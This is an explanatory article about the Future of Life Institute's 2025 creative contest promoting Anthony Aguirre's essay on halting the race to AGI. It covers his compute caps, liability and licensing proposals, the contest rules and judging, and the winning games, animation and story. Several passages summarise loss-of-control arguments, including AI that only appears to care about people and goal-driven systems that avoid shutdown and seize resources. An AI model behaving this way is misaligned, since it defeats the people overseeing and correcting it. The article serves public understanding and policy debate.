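# The Keep the Future Human Creative Contest

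## What the contest asked people to communicate

The Keep the Future Human Creative Contest was a prize competition for digital media about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the limits governments might put on it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, opened it on 3 September 2025 with more than $100,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any medium, but their work had to bring the ideas in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to a wider audience. FLI received more than 300 submissions. In December 2025 it announced 24 winners (five grand prizes, ten runners-up and nine special prizes), according to its newsletter for that month, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).

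The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, describes its mission as steering powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". It grades AI companies on safety, funds research fellowships and campaigns for regulation. Aguirre co-founded FLI and was its executive director when the contest ran; its *Anthony Aguirre* page now lists him as president and CEO. He is also a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-founded the forecasting platform Metaculus. He wrote the essay in his own name, with a note that its opinions are compatible with FLI's official position but are not a statement of it.

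The essay came out in March 2025 and is about sixty pages long. The contest's rules page, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, advised entrants to set aside two to three hours to read it before choosing what to make.

### What Aguirre means by AGI

The contest's rules page introduced artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "human-level AI", which is how it is usually defined. In his essay, Aguirre thinks this a poor definition, because people differ enormously in their ability at any given task and because AI is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He instead defines AGI by three properties, one for each letter. Autonomy is the capacity to carry out long, consequential tasks without much human oversight. Generality is breadth, including the ability to do things that nobody specifically trained the system to do. Intelligence is competence, and a system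 counts as strong in it when it matches human experts at what it does best. Full AGI has all three, at or above the level of top human experts. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms even large groups of experts working together.

Medicine shows what changes when one system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence because it is superhuman at that task. It is also narrow and passive, and a biologist decides what to do with its predictions. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model, has generality, but Aguirre rates it below expert level and does not count it as autonomous. In a footnote, he imagines a system with all three properties in a research hospital. It would analyse all incoming patient data, keep up with every new medical paper, design treatments, manage clinical trials and schedule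 the staff, leaving the doctors little to decide. It could do this for several hospitals at once. The same footnote describes an identical system hacking and blackmailing thousands of victims simultaneously for a crime syndicate.

### Why he expects the race to end in loss of control

Aguirre argues that companies want the full combination because only it can replace a worker outright, and labour is a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Governments want it because they fear that a rival will get AGI first and gain a military advantage nobody can overcome.

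He sees four ways such a race could end. Agreement or outside force may stop it. One party may win, which requires both building AGI and preventing everyone else from building it. The racers may destroy one another's ability to continue. Or several of them may reach superintelligence at about the same time. A country close to winning would invite attack, because its nuclear-armed rivals would foresee their disempowerment. If nobody wins, developers in a hurry will neglect the slow work that control requires, and the AI will end up in charge. He therefore thinks stopping the race is the only outcome people should want.

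Several arguments support the claim that control would fail. Developers can train a system to behave as though it cares about human wishes, but Aguirre holds that they have no method, even in theory, for making it actually care. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. People can also lose control without the AI misbehaving. A chief executive whose competitors take advice from faster, better-informed AI systems has to use them too, and after enough good advice ends up just approving what the AI recommends. AGI would also, by definition, be good at AI research, so it could improve itself and would not stay near the human level for long.

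Aguirre compares a person in command of superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the difference in speed and complexity would make the word "control" meaningless. The comparison draws on Ashby's law, a principle from control theory which holds, roughly, that a controller must be able to vary in as many ways as the thing it controls. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics. The argument from delegation is probably stronger, because it would still apply if researchers learned to make AI perfectly obedient.

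### The four measures

Aguirre's policy depends on controlling hardware. Software can be copied across borders for free, but the most capable AI needs huge quantities of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Chips can also have built-in locks, like those that disable stolen phones, which stop the chips from working unless a "governor" keeps renewing permission.

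The first measure is accounting for computing power, counted in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Developers would report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. That running speed corresponds to a cluster of about a thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By the essay's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put it just over the reporting threshold. A small model's total would include that of any larger model whose output it learned from.

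*Keep the Future Human* also proposes hard caps on computation, starting at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for operation. The training cap is about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, and as of March 2025 no model had reached it. The operation cap is tighter than it looks, because Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to solve abstract puzzles at a human pace.

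The third measure would make developers strictly liable for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, so they would be liable for harm even if no one could prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that everyone responsible for the product is liable and they settle the shares among themselves. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases. Strict liability would not apply if the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive, safe, or at least ten times below the compute caps.

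The last part of the plan is tiered safety regulation. Much of it depends on the "safety case", a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. A regulator must approve the safety case.

| Risk tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
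| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold and GPT-4 are both in tier 1. A short video or a game can easily blur the line between tiers 3 and 4. Aguirre says that "we must not build AGI" under present conditions, and his slogan is about closing the gates to it, but his draft regulations would allow AGI if its developer could guarantee that it was safe. He expects that nobody could do so soon. He would prohibit outright only systems above the caps, and only until an international agreement lifted the caps. He admits that the caps are too blunt to stop AGI unless governments set them quite low. They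 are aimed mainly at superintelligence, and he relies mostly on liability and licensing to control AGI.

He would begin in the United States, where the government would first ask companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap, then make registration compulsory and impose chip requirements. A treaty including China would come later, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

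### Tool AI

Aguirre would instead build Tool AI, meaning systems that stay out of the triple overlap and that people can control to a degree that matches the systems' power. People would still make the key decisions. If a system acts alone, its makers would have to supply a guarantee consisting of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The most ambitious guarantee is a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. When he wrote, such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties.

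He argues that the world would lose "surprisingly little", since human physicists, for example, could advance nuclear physics with better tools and without an artificial physicist. He grants that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real loss, but argues that people who wait can still get the benefits of AGI once it is safe, while a fatal mistake cannot be undone. He doesn't present Tool AI as harmless, and compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous, but not in the way a pet tiger is. He says fraud, job losses and manipulative media would remain, and his answer to whether society can manage them is "a clear...maybe". He has since continued the theme in a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre*.

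### A contested proposal

The most serious published objection to Aguirre's caps is that they limit computation when capability is what matters, and better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation every year. Some people who raise this objection want superintelligence stopped as much as Aguirre does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that thresholds would need periodic revision for this reason. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which summarises Aguirre's plan among others, warns that unmonitored chips become a risk if algorithms keep improving, and proposes bans on specific lines of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and treats limits on research as necessary for any plan to succeed. *The Closing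 Window* (2026) likewise pairs its compute threshold with restrictions on research that would weaken it, whereas Aguirre's four measures include no such restrictions.

The essay cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. It acknowledges that a cap would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of nearly 100 in five years, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which the essay would only require developers to report, could then match the performance of a 10^27 FLOP run at the outset.

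He answers that the international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, and that even an imperfect cap would give people time to build better institutions. This is fair but only partly answers the objection, because each reduction would bring smaller and more ordinary clusters of chips under control, and he concedes that cheaper hardware adds to this problem. The plan depends on regulators being able to tighten the rules faster than researchers can get around them.

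Audiences were more likely to raise a blunter objection, that if one country stops, its rivals will race ahead. Aguirre replies that AGI takes power from whoever builds it, so the contest between states is "a suicide race rather than a winnable one". He points to the arms agreements that Washington and Moscow made after reaching the same view of nuclear war. His reply would persuade only governments that accept its premise. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

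### The four goals

FLI wanted the contest to change those prevailing attitudes. The rules on the Keep The Future Human page set four goals: bring the essay's main ideas to more people, get those people to think more deeply about them, start a public discussion, and prompt real-world action.

These goals can conflict. A frightening two-minute clip may reach many people without teaching them what a compute cap is, while an accurate guide to the liability rules may find few readers. The rules also required entrants to show that they understood the essay and to "explore or engage with" its ideas. That wording did not require agreement, but it would have been hard for a sceptical work to meet the fourth goal, action "to further the ideas", so in practice FLI was asking for advocacy.

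When recruiting entrants online, FLI described the aim more broadly as raising awareness of existential risk from AI, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. A short story about extinction could fit that description without mentioning Tool AI or any of the four measures. The judging criteria were narrower and required every entry to engage with the essay.

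## How entry, prizes and judging worked

### Dates and eligibility

Entrants had almost three months to read the essay and make something. FLI launched the contest on 3 September, opened submissions on 1 November and closed them at 23:59 UTC on 30 November. In the rules on its *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* page (Future of Life Institute, 2025), FLI promised to contact entrants in early December and announce the results publicly in the middle of that month. People who were unsure could register anyway and get reminders. In a call for entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, FLI also offered a free merchandise item to everyone who registered (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

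FLI set no age limit and accepted entrants from anywhere in the world. Winners had to be somewhere FLI could send money, and those under 18 had to name a sponsor to receive it for them. Teams decided how to split a prize. Entrants could submit several works but win with only one, and each work needed an English version.

### What entrants sent

Entries had to be original, digital and unpublished, and take no more than 20 minutes to enjoy, which FLI equated with about 3,500 words of text. The essay takes two to three hours to read, at least six times the limit, so anyone who tried to cover all of it had to condense it heavily. FLI gave no equivalent for games, where the time depends on the player.

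Entrants supplied a link to their work, which could be on a website, in a Google Doc or in a cloud folder. They filled in a form with a title, a short description, a featured image and details of the team, and explained how the work served the contest's intentions and engaged with the essay's core ideas. FLI warned them that the judges would assess the whole submission, including the title, description and image.

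The form also asked for an AI usage statement, a rating from 0 to 10 with one sentence of description. Zero meant "not even spellcheck" and 10 meant that AI had generated everything. FLI permitted any amount of AI use and asked only that entrants think about how and when they used it. The idea may have come from the essay's acknowledgements, where Aguirre rates his own work 3 out of 10. He had used Claude and ChatGPT for some editing and to look for weaknesses. He jokes that the scale is well established, then admits that it doesn't exist but says it should. The rating is a rough measure because entrants scored themselves and FLI defined only the two ends of the scale. A writer who had a chatbot edit every paragraph and an animator who generated all the backgrounds might both have chosen 3. FLI did not include the rating in its judging criteria.

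Entrants could add a distribution plan. FLI suggested that they name a channel to publish on and identify their audience as specifically as possible. It also suggested explaining how that audience would find the work and how the entrant would spend a $500 grant on promoting it.

FLI disqualified any work that appeared online more than 48 hours before the results. Winners were to publish within those 48 hours, and other entrants could publish however they liked once they knew they had not won. This let FLI present the winning works as new and release them together. But entrants could not show the judges that strangers had watched a film to the end or shared it, so the judges had to assess reach from entrants' plans.

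### Formats and special prizes

FLI listed a dozen kinds of work it would like to see rather than setting entry categories. Half were ways of restating the essay: a video essay of 10 to 15 minutes, a set of short videos on single insights or chapters, an animated explainer, a comic-book version, an infographic or web page covering the appendices, and the diagrams that the essay "should have had but didn't".

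The other six involved making something new. Entrants could write a plank for a political party's platform (or a platform for a new party), or a 3,000-word story in which someone in 2050 looks back on how humanity came to flourish. They could build a demonstration of the good and harm present-day AI can do, a tycoon-style game about a society developing superintelligence, or an online forum with a plan for mobilising its members. They could also run a workshop and submit an anthology of what the participants made. FLI stressed that these were only suggestions.

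Categories came in afterwards, if at all. The judges could give special prizes to works that were the best of their kind, and would settle on the kinds only once they had seen the entries. FLI offered five examples:

- the best explainer of the full essay
- the best positive vision of a human future with AI, including how people got there
- the best youth submission, from a team whose members were all under 21
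- the best international submission, in English and at least one other language
- the most innovative format

This was convenient for FLI, which could reward a good board game or song without having foreseen it. It was less convenient for entrants, because a team of teenagers, or one willing to pay for a translation, could not be sure there would be a prize for youth or for a second language.

### The money

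| Prize | Number announced | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Runner-up prize | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Special prize | up to 5 | $2,500 | up to $12,500 |
| All cash prizes | up to 20 | | up to $112,500 |

The grand and runner-up prizes totaled $100,000, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertised "$100,000+" because there were also special prizes. FLI later gave nine special prizes, four more than its announced maximum. About 300 entries arrived, so the announced pool averaged about $375 per entry, and each entry had roughly a one in fifteen chance of winning a prize. That average is poor pay for an animated film, but reasonable for a short story by someone who wanted to write one anyway.

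Besides the prizes, FLI might give a mini-grant of $500 or more to help promote a work with a particularly strong distribution plan. In one part of the rules, FLI said it would consider anyone who submitted a plan, but in another it mentioned only prize-winning works. At least some of this money was paid out. A group of musicians and theatre artists, which was raising funds for a music video on Manifund's *PaperClip Apocalypse* page, reported there that the contest had given it $500 to market its song. Prize-winners were also due a paperback of the essay and some branded clothing.

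FLI also offered a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone who referred a new entrant, provided that the entrant or their team completed a sincere submission. Entrants named their referrer on the form, so referrers didn't have to hand out codes. Entrants needed no previous knowledge of AI. A teacher who persuaded a class of twenty to take part could in principle have collected $600 in vouchers, which is more than a mini-grant. The sincerity requirement was FLI's only safeguard against careless entries made for the sake of the voucher.

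### What the judges looked for

FLI published three judging criteria without weights. One, engagement, covered both how well an entry showed an understanding of the essay and how well it served the contest's four goals, so an accurate summary that most people wouldn't finish might meet the first part and fail the second. Another, creative execution, meant the quality of the craft.

The remaining criterion, "Accessibility & Portability", was how easily a wide range of people could get and enjoy a work. A game that runs in a phone's browser would have an advantage over one that needs a headset. Judging on this criterion also included the strength of the distribution plan, so an entrant who left out the "optional" plan could lose points. FLI's EA Forum post gave a shorter version of the criteria that didn't mention this, so entrants who relied on the post could easily have missed it.

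Factual accuracy was not a criterion. It had been one in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), an earlier contest for works about the dangers of superintelligence, which required entries to fit the science of AI or describe plausible scenarios. FLI had also recommended that those entrants read arguments against its own position, in case their audiences were sceptical. The nearest equivalent in 2025 was an understanding of Aguirre's essay, which a work could have shown even if it repeated one of his mistakes.

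### An author judging works about his own essay

FLI named only one judge, "Anthony", the essay's author. The others were unnamed "colleagues at the Future of Life Institute", whereas the 2024 contest had nine named judges, eight of them from outside FLI.

There are good reasons to have Aguirre as a judge. He knows the essay better than anyone, and could tell at once if a game had confused his ban on systems above the compute caps with his licensing scheme for AGI. A sponsor that wants to spread a particular message may also reasonably ask the person who wrote it whether a work conveys it accurately.

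He was much less suited to judging accessibility. Someone who has spent years on an argument fills in the missing steps without noticing, and cannot easily tell whether a nineteen-year-old who has never heard of a compute cap will follow a four-minute video about one. Entrants also had a reason to flatter him, because anyone who dwelt on a weak point in his plan, such as what happens to the caps when algorithms improve, would have been asking him to reward criticism of his own work. Nothing indicates that he marked critics down, but a sensible entrant would have hesitated to take the risk. His fellow judges worked for the organisation he directed, so they were less likely than outsiders to overrule him.

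Other contests limit these problems in different ways. In *How Quantum is Life?* (2025), an essay competition run by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which Aguirre also helped to found, experts rate the finalists without seeing their names. Blind judging would have been hard in the creative contest, because a distribution plan that lists the entrant's own channels identifies the entrant. The Future of Life Institute left most of the decision to the public in a meme contest about Emilia Javorsky's essay on AI and cancer. It offered a $100 gift card for any meme that reached 1,000 likes, $500 for the most-liked meme and $250 for its team's favourite. Likes measure reach directly but don't reliably show whether anyone understood the argument, and the creative contest couldn't have used them anyway because it banned early publication.

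It would probably have been better for Aguirre to check entries for fidelity to the essay, and for a few people who had never read it to judge whether the entries were easy to follow. But time was limited. FLI planned to contact entrants in early December, only days after the deadline, although the judges could have started on early entries in November. If all 300 entries had run the full 20 minutes, one judge would have needed 100 hours to get through them. FLI did not say whether every judge would see every entry.

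### A worked example

Kayode Adekoya's *When the Machines Remembered Us* (2025) follows the suggestion of a story told from 2050. Adekoya, an economist in Lagos who founded the AI safety advocacy platform The AI Guardian, posted his entry on the EA Forum with a distribution plan and a statement of how it met the contest's aims. The posted version is a concept and a six-part outline, much shorter than the 3,000 words FLI had in mind.

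The narrator, Oluwatosin Olusegun, is an economist and educator in Lagos who records a lecture for her students. She remembers the 2020s as a time of deepfakes and mistrust, when governments raced for AI supremacy. A movement called Keep the Future Human spreads. Then, between 2030 and 2040, nations agree ethics compacts, schools teach "digital empathy" and a Human Purpose Index measures well-being beyond GDP. In 2040 a global AI system called Athena begins to reason about human ethics, and recites an African lullaby to comfort a grieving community during a broadcast about a climate crisis. Eventually 160 nations sign a Covenant of Coexistence, and citizens contribute stories and ethical commentaries each year to retrain the AI systems.

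On engagement, the entry shares the essay's mood more than its argument. It includes the race between governments and the hope for better institutions. In *Engineering the future* (2025), Aguirre also wants new ways for people to establish what is true and to coordinate on a large scale, with AI helping. But the outline doesn't include compute caps, liability or licensing, and it never distinguishes Tool AI from AGI. A bigger problem is that Athena's moral awakening simply happens, and the covenant comes later. In the essay's *Executive summary* (2025), Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors, but only after it has the science and institutions to do so safely, and by a deliberate decision of humanity as a whole. The narrator also concludes that "safety is not in walls or code", while Aguirre's plan depends on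 limits built into chips and, ideally, on mathematical proofs about software.

A defender could reply that FLI asked for works that explore the essay, and that a story serves part of the essay's purpose if it persuades readers they have a say in the future. Adekoya makes roughly this case in his statement, saying that the story turns abstract ideas into lived experience and shows that safety requires humility, culture and compassion. But he doesn't connect the story to any of Aguirre's specific proposals, and a reader moved to act would not learn from the outline what to ask a government for.

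The lullaby is the best-executed part because it is a single event that readers can picture. Much of the rest names policies, such as "Technologies of Tenderness", without a scene showing how they changed anyone's life. The narrator also becomes "Amara" in the epilogue, a mistake that proofreading should have caught.

The entry is strongest on accessibility. Anyone with a browser can read it, and Adekoya planned an audio version. He already had a Substack newsletter and a Facebook page, and planned to run a two-week social media campaign, hold an online discussion and share the work through groups such as Effective Altruism Nigeria. He also planned to serialise it with a political platform, another of FLI's suggested formats. His budget allocates the full $500: $150 for paid promotion, $100 each for visuals and narration, and $75 each for the discussion and outreach. The audience is less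 well defined. He names young professionals, researchers, students and policymakers across Africa and the wider Global South, as well as people already interested in AI safety, although FLI had advised entrants that a broad audience is much harder to reach. He does not say how many followers his channels had.

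## The winning works and how they present the essay

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave five grand prizes, ten runner-up prizes and nine special prizes, so at most 8% of the submissions won something. In its newsletter, FLI put the awards at over $100,000 in total but did not state the value of a special prize. The grand and runner-up prizes accounted for $100,000. The published total is consistent with FLI either paying all nine special prizes at the announced $2,500, for another $22,500, or dividing the $12,500 it had budgeted for five special prizes among the nine winners, about $1,400 each.

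The newsletter described only the grand prize winners and linked to a separate list of the others.

| Grand prize winner | Makers | Format | Closest of FLI's suggested formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Choice Before Us* | Nick Shapiro | Browser game about running an AI company | Tycoon-style game |
| *The Alignment Game* | Radina Kraeva | Interactive policy simulation | Tycoon-style game, loosely |
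| *The AI After Tomorrow* | Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi | Print-and-play board game | None |
| *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* | Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder | 3D animation | Animated explainer |
| *The Button* | Vaibhav Jain | Short story | Story told from 2050, loosely |

In an endorsement on Keep The Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans* page, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the essay in three points: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and they could have those benefits without it. All five winning works deal with the danger, and they differ much more in how fully they show AGI's appeal, the alternative to it, or the four measures Aguirre proposes. FLI's descriptions of the works are only a few sentences long, so a work may include ideas that its description omits.

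### *The Choice Before Us*

Nick Shapiro explained his design in a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. He makes games, sometimes professionally, and had wanted for a while to make an incremental game, in which players collect a resource and spend it on upgrades that help them collect it faster. He wrote that "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't," and hoped people would share his with friends and relatives who had heard of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) but didn't see why it mattered.

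The player runs a small AI lab. As the lab grows, a rival appears and the two begin to race. If the player builds too slowly, the rival steals their resources. If the player builds too fast without alignment, everyone loses. Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a possible safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and face a shutdown. By then the world has begun to depend on the player's inventions in medicine, materials and climate, so the pressure continues. The player wins by building Tool AI, which has a limited scope and helps people without replacing them.

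Shapiro turns Aguirre's definition of AGI into a set of upgrades. Autonomy, generality and intelligence rise as the player unlocks breakthroughs, and together they push the lab's systems towards the AGI threshold. One player described realising that they had been unlocking A, G and I separately as ways to level up. This is a good use of the genre, because players of incremental games already want to buy upgrades. A player can get close to AGI through a series of attractive purchases without deciding to build it, and a company could plausibly do the same.

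The race works similarly. Aguirre has to persuade his readers that sensible people would join a race they expect to end badly, whereas Shapiro makes the player one of those people. Anyone who slows down for safety loses resources to the rival, which is a reason to speed up again. But the race is between two companies, and in Shapiro's account there are no nuclear-armed states that might attack a country close to winning, and nobody has to negotiate with China. That leaves out the part of the problem that many people think makes a halt impossible.

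The framework is also easier on the player than a real one would be. Shapiro describes a single framework that passes or fails, and he doesn't say what rules it contains, so a player might finish without learning what a compute cap is. In the game, a rival that cheats will probably get caught, whereas Aguirre's plan needs hardware controls and an international agency to catch cheats. Supporting the framework also helps the player's business, since it is likely to remove their competitor. People would reasonably suspect a real company's motives if it lobbied for rules that would close its main rival.

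Shapiro's decision to keep up the pressure after the rival has gone is better. People in the game still want more of what the lab makes, which resembles Aguirre's argument that people can hand over control because AI is useful, without any AI misbehaving. This also makes the benefits of AI part of the difficulty, so the player has to deal with Russell's second point as well as his first.

The third point comes from Tool AI. Shapiro thinks the game is optimistic overall, because players can create "amazing gifts for humanity" and still keep control. But its hero is the head of an AI lab who moves fast enough to survive the competition and carefully enough to avoid disaster. AI companies often justify their part in the race in much the same way. Aguirre doesn't trust competing companies to be that careful, so he wants governments to limit them. Shapiro doesn't say whether a player who opposes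 the framework can still win. If they can, they could conclude that a good enough chief executive makes regulation unnecessary, which is nearly the opposite of the essay's argument.

As the player's AI gets more powerful, the game's interface may start to misbehave. Shapiro designed this to make misaligned AI feel real and a little unsettling, and the effect probably does that better than a paragraph of explanation could. But it may also give players the wrong idea of what to look out for, because a glitching screen is a visible warning, and the kind of system Aguirre fears, which only acts as though it cares about people, might give none.

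Shapiro says he optimised the work as a game, not a simulation, and made trade-offs for fun, though he doesn't list them. He did try to stay faithful to "the spirit of reality", which he considers less forgiving than fiction, where the good guys win because they are the good guys or because the plot needs them to. How often players lose therefore shows only how hard he made the game, not the real odds of disaster. As in almost any game, a player who destroys humanity can start again, whereas Aguirre's case for waiting rests on the fact that nobody could do that in real life.

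### The other two games

Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game: Can You Keep the Future Human?* moves the player from a company into government. As an "AI Policy Czar" in 2025 and 2026, the player makes seven decisions on compute limits, AI autonomy, liability and global collaboration. The decisions change public trust, international cooperation and the risk of AGI, and lead to one of six futures.

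Compute limits and liability come directly from Aguirre's four measures, and global collaboration matches his hope for a treaty. Kraeva therefore seems to cover more of his policy than Shapiro does, although FLI's description includes neither Tool AI nor the licensing of risky systems. Her title is a little misleading, since "alignment" usually refers to a technical research problem and her player decides on matters of law and diplomacy.

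Even if each decision had only two options, there would be 128 routes to the six endings, or about 21 per ending. Players therefore can't tell from the ending alone which of their decisions mattered, so they would have to watch how risk, trust and cooperation changed during the game. Tracking three quantities does at least allow for dilemmas, such as a strict limit that reduces the risk of AGI but makes the government less popular.

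Kraeva's biggest simplification is to let one official decide everything, which is unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute newsletter that announced her prize also reported that the White House had ordered federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state laws on AI, months after the Senate had rejected a ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1. In the same month, New York's governor had signed a state law on advanced AI. The player can impose strict liability just by choosing it, but a real czar would have to get it past Congress, the states and the companies.

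*The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a printable cooperative board game for two people. The players try to discover four Solutions that will contain an AGI before six Consequences occur and threaten humanity. The structure is similar to that of *Pandemic*, a popular cooperative game about finding four cures before disease gets out of hand.

The two players in Malfa and Tognozzi's game win or lose together, which suits Aguirre's claim that nobody wins a race to AGI. But the rules also give them a common goal from the first turn, so although they have to work out how to cooperate, neither has to wonder whether the other will. Aguirre's plan is difficult precisely because companies and governments don't have a common goal, and each fears that the others will go ahead.

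Having players "discover" the Solutions could also leave people thinking that the world is still waiting for a good idea. Aguirre thinks the measures are already known and that current technology is enough to carry them out, so what remains is getting governments to adopt them. The game has four Solutions and the essay has four measures, though FLI doesn't say whether they are the same. The players are containing an AGI whose rise has already begun, whereas Aguirre wants governments to act before anyone builds one.

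### The animation and the story

Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* explains the essay the most directly of the five. The 3D animation walks through the race to AGI and a safer path, covering the four measures and what viewers can do to help. FLI's description of this work is the only one to mention all four measures, and the only one to mention action by the audience, which was one of the contest's four goals.

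One advantage of an animation over a game is that everyone who watches to the end gets the same material in the same order, while a player who loses early may never reach the part about Tool AI. But viewers make no decisions, so although they can learn that companies feel pressure to race, they don't feel it themselves.

The title "Will AI Destroy Humanity?" is narrower than Aguirre's argument. He fears human extinction, but he also describes a future in which people survive and AI makes all the important decisions, and the essay's website refers to human "replacement". A viewer who comes for an answer about destruction may be relieved that people survive in that second future. The title is still much better for a video than one about delegation, and the judges took titles into account.

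FLI describes the measures in the animation as ways to prevent "uncontrolled" AGI. That word does not rule out the licensed AGI in Aguirre's draft rules.

As FLI describes it, Vaibhav Jain's *The Button* contains the least policy. Jain tells the story from the perspective of an alignment researcher at a fictional leading AI lab who is terrified of winning the race to AGI. The story starts from the idea that the people building AGI might not want to build it.

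This uses one person to illustrate an argument that Aguirre makes mostly about companies and states. If the staff of a leading lab are frightened and carry on anyway, the race can continue without villains, and appealing to the good intentions of people in the industry won't end it. That supports Aguirre's view that the limits have to come from outside the industry. But a reader could also draw the more comforting conclusion that the people building the technology are worried and conscientious and will stop in time. FLI's description doesn't mention caps, liability or Tool AI, which would steer readers away from that conclusion.

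FLI exaggerates when it calls the people inside the companies "the most overlooked perspective in the AI safety conversation". The same newsletter promoted a podcast interview with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, about how the race undermines safety. Fiction can still offer a perspective that an interview with a former employee can't, because Jain's researcher has not left.

### A special prize for an Instagram series

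One of the nine special prizes went to *Popping the AI barrier*, a series of four Instagram carousels, which are posts made up of several images that people swipe through. Each chapter's title is a play on a pop song:

- "What was AI made for?", after Billie Eilish, is about what people were trying to create before AI became "a headline, a threat, or a miracle".
- "When did AI get hot?", after Sabrina Carpenter, is about how everyone came to want a piece of it.
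- "Paint the code red", after Doja Cat, deals with progress that outpaces ethics.
- "AI too well", after Taylor Swift, looks back over the missed warnings.

The makers arranged the chapters as a plot so that readers would look forward to the next post. They put questions on the last slide to get people talking. They wanted to reach younger people, especially women, who care about technology but learn more by scrolling than by reading long essays. The format, the jokes and the length all follow from this choice of audience, which is much more specific than "the general public".

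The project's introduction presents the series as a breakdown of ideas from the essay, but the chapter summaries concentrate on how AI reached its present state and what could go wrong, and don't mention the four measures or Tool AI. According to the last chapter, people now know the risks of AGI too well to repeat their mistakes. That fits social media, where societies arguably did learn from experience, better than AGI, because Aguirre's central fear is a mistake that nobody would get the chance to repeat.

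The makers don't say which category they won. The series could have qualified as an innovative format or, less obviously, as an explainer. The song *PaperClip Apocalypse* may also have won a prize. It received a $500 marketing grant, but that doesn't prove it won, because FLI's rules were inconsistent about who could get these grants.

### Suggested formats and winning formats

Of the grand prize winners, only Sixsmith and Stadhouder's animation closely matches an item on FLI's list of suggestions. Keep The Future Human had suggested a tycoon-style game about society, and Shapiro and Kraeva each used about half of the suggestion. Shapiro kept the business management but simulated one lab and its rival instead of a whole society, while Kraeva dropped the business and kept the wider society, including public trust and international cooperation.

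Jain departed further from FLI's suggestion of a story told from 2050. His researcher is still in the middle of the race and doesn't know how it will end. This probably helps the writer, because a narrator who already lives in a happy future has little left to fear. But *The Button*, unlike the suggested story, therefore doesn't have to explain how anyone solved the problem.

The board game wasn't on the list. It was also an unusual entry for a digital media contest, since players need a printer and a table. But FLI had asked only that entrants supply their work in digital form, and a printable file meets that requirement.

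Three of the five grand prizes went to games, and none went to a video essay, a comic, an infographic, a party platform or an online forum. Games suit this essay because much of it is about incentives, and players can feel an incentive that readers have to take on trust. The result doesn't establish that the judges preferred games, because FLI's newsletter gave no breakdown of the submissions by format. Three out of five would be unremarkable if half of the entries were games, but would suggest either a strong preference or unusually good games if only one in twenty were.

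## How far the works travelled

No audience figures seem to be available for the five grand prize works. The Future of Life Institute gave no figures for views, plays or downloads when it announced the winners in December 2025, and none of the five works appears to have attracted press coverage. The institute judged entrants partly on their distribution plans, but it has not reported how the winners carried them out.

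FLI announced the winners in its newsletter, which has more than 70,000 subscribers. The contest came after three items on AI company safety grades and American AI law, and readers had to follow a link to see any of the works. If one subscriber in fifty had clicked on a given link, about 1,400 people would have reached that work. Most of them would already have known something about AI risk, so they would not have been the wider audience FLI wanted.

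### How players received *The Choice Before Us*

The most detailed public reaction to any of the winners seems to be a few comments under Nick Shapiro's LessWrong post, *A browser game about AI safety*. One commenter noticed that the upgrades were autonomy, generality and intelligence, called the game "cool" and compared it to *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game in which the player is an AI that puts making paperclips above everything else.

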